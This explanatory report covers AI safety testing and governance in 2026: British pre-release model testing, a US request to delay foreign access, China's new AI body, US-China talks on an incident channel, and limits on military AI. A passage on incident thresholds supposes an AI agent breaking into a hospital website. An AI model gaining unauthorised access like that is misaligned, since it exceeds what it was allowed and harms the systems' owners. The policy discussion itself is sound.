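Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that represent jumps in capability for the whole industry. Testers may switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who stole its weights, but these tests do not show how often ordinary customers would see dangerous behaviour.

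AISI is not a regulator and cannot stop a release over a bad test result. It can tell the developer, warn ministers and publish some of what it found. The developer then decides whether to fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead. The EU's AI Office has binding powers over models on the European market, and the US government showed in June that it could force a model offline, but neither has to act on a British test result.

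Testers also have to decide how much to publish. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, and "selective disclosure" of the rest. Details of a successful jailbreak could help an attacker, and a developer could train its next model on published test questions. Selective disclosure is sensible, but a foreign government then has to trust a result that it cannot fully repeat.

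Germany will face the same questions. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, and four cities are competing to host it. Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute's location matters far less than its mandate and what happens when it finds a serious risk.

### When Washington asked to go first

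In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico reported the request, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request may explain why AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

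A senior American official, quoted in Mint, said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw a model. There is some logic to this, because a model that finds software flaws better than most experts gives an advantage to whichever government gets it first, even an ally that wants it only for testing. The request therefore worked rather like an export control, but there was no formal rule behind it and no licence that Britain could apply for.

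The White House reportedly withdrew the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, though the only source for this seems to be a Telegraph report. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the original request a ban, which is too strong if Britain only had to wait its turn.

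Light regulation helped make these tests possible, because a British institute and an American company could arrange them without a treaty or new law. But because the arrangement was informal, the US government could interrupt the tests with a request. A binding agreement on access would be more secure, but the United States would be unlikely to sign one that guaranteed a foreign government access to a model before US agencies had seen it.

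### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Testers could not work out what to measure from aims this general.

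Twelve of the founding members are in Asia and ten in Africa, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The others include Russia, Brazil and Serbia. Judging by the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, Kenya is the only founder that also belongs to the network of AI institutes. The United States, Britain and the EU did not sign.

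The organisation could give countries with little AI research a say in rules that other countries would otherwise write for them. It could also lead to a second set of standards, so that a Kenyan company has to deal with both. American export controls would complicate any shared computing project, because China, Russia and Venezuela are in Country Group D:5 and a data centre run for them would need licences for advanced American chips. This might push the members towards Chinese chips and open-weight models, which they can use without American permission.

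### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. These led to a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, which went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to four attendees, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Export controls had made it harder to discuss safety, although China might have raised them in any talks with Washington that year.

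The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. By September, American and Chinese officials were discussing AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", diplomatic wording that could apply to almost any meeting.

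That month's summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the governments agreed to keep talking, through what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

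Deciding what counts as serious may be difficult. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American AI agent broke into a Chengdu hospital's website and read some files without damaging anything, the incident would meet Triolo's criterion but probably not Chan's.

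Triolo also thinks each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on a warning it never received. Light domestic rules could therefore directly weaken an international arrangement. The Trump administration may have begun to address this in October, when its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models.

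Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a small step from talks towards common testing methods. By early December, neither government seems to have published shared practices, a threshold for the incident channel or the name of the office that would answer a call.

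The dialogue has not loosened export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### Agreements on what AI may not do

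It is the United States and China that have agreed on common limits, although they trust each other much less than the members of the testing network do. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

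These limits were easier to accept because they apply to the two countries' own armed forces. They cost developers nothing, and neither country has to let the other test a model. But compliance is hard to check, and the limits leave a lot undefined. For example, a commander with ten minutes to approve 200 targets chosen by an AI system has three seconds for each, and could still count as being involved in the decision.

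Governments have made much less progress on common limits for commercial developers. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. They want developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A containment standard might be easier to agree on than a limit on capability, because a developer could follow it and still build the model. But inspectors would have to enter private laboratories in several countries, which no government has offered to allow.

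Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI and plans to make it the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need the Trump administration's agreement for anything it wants the whole group to adopt.
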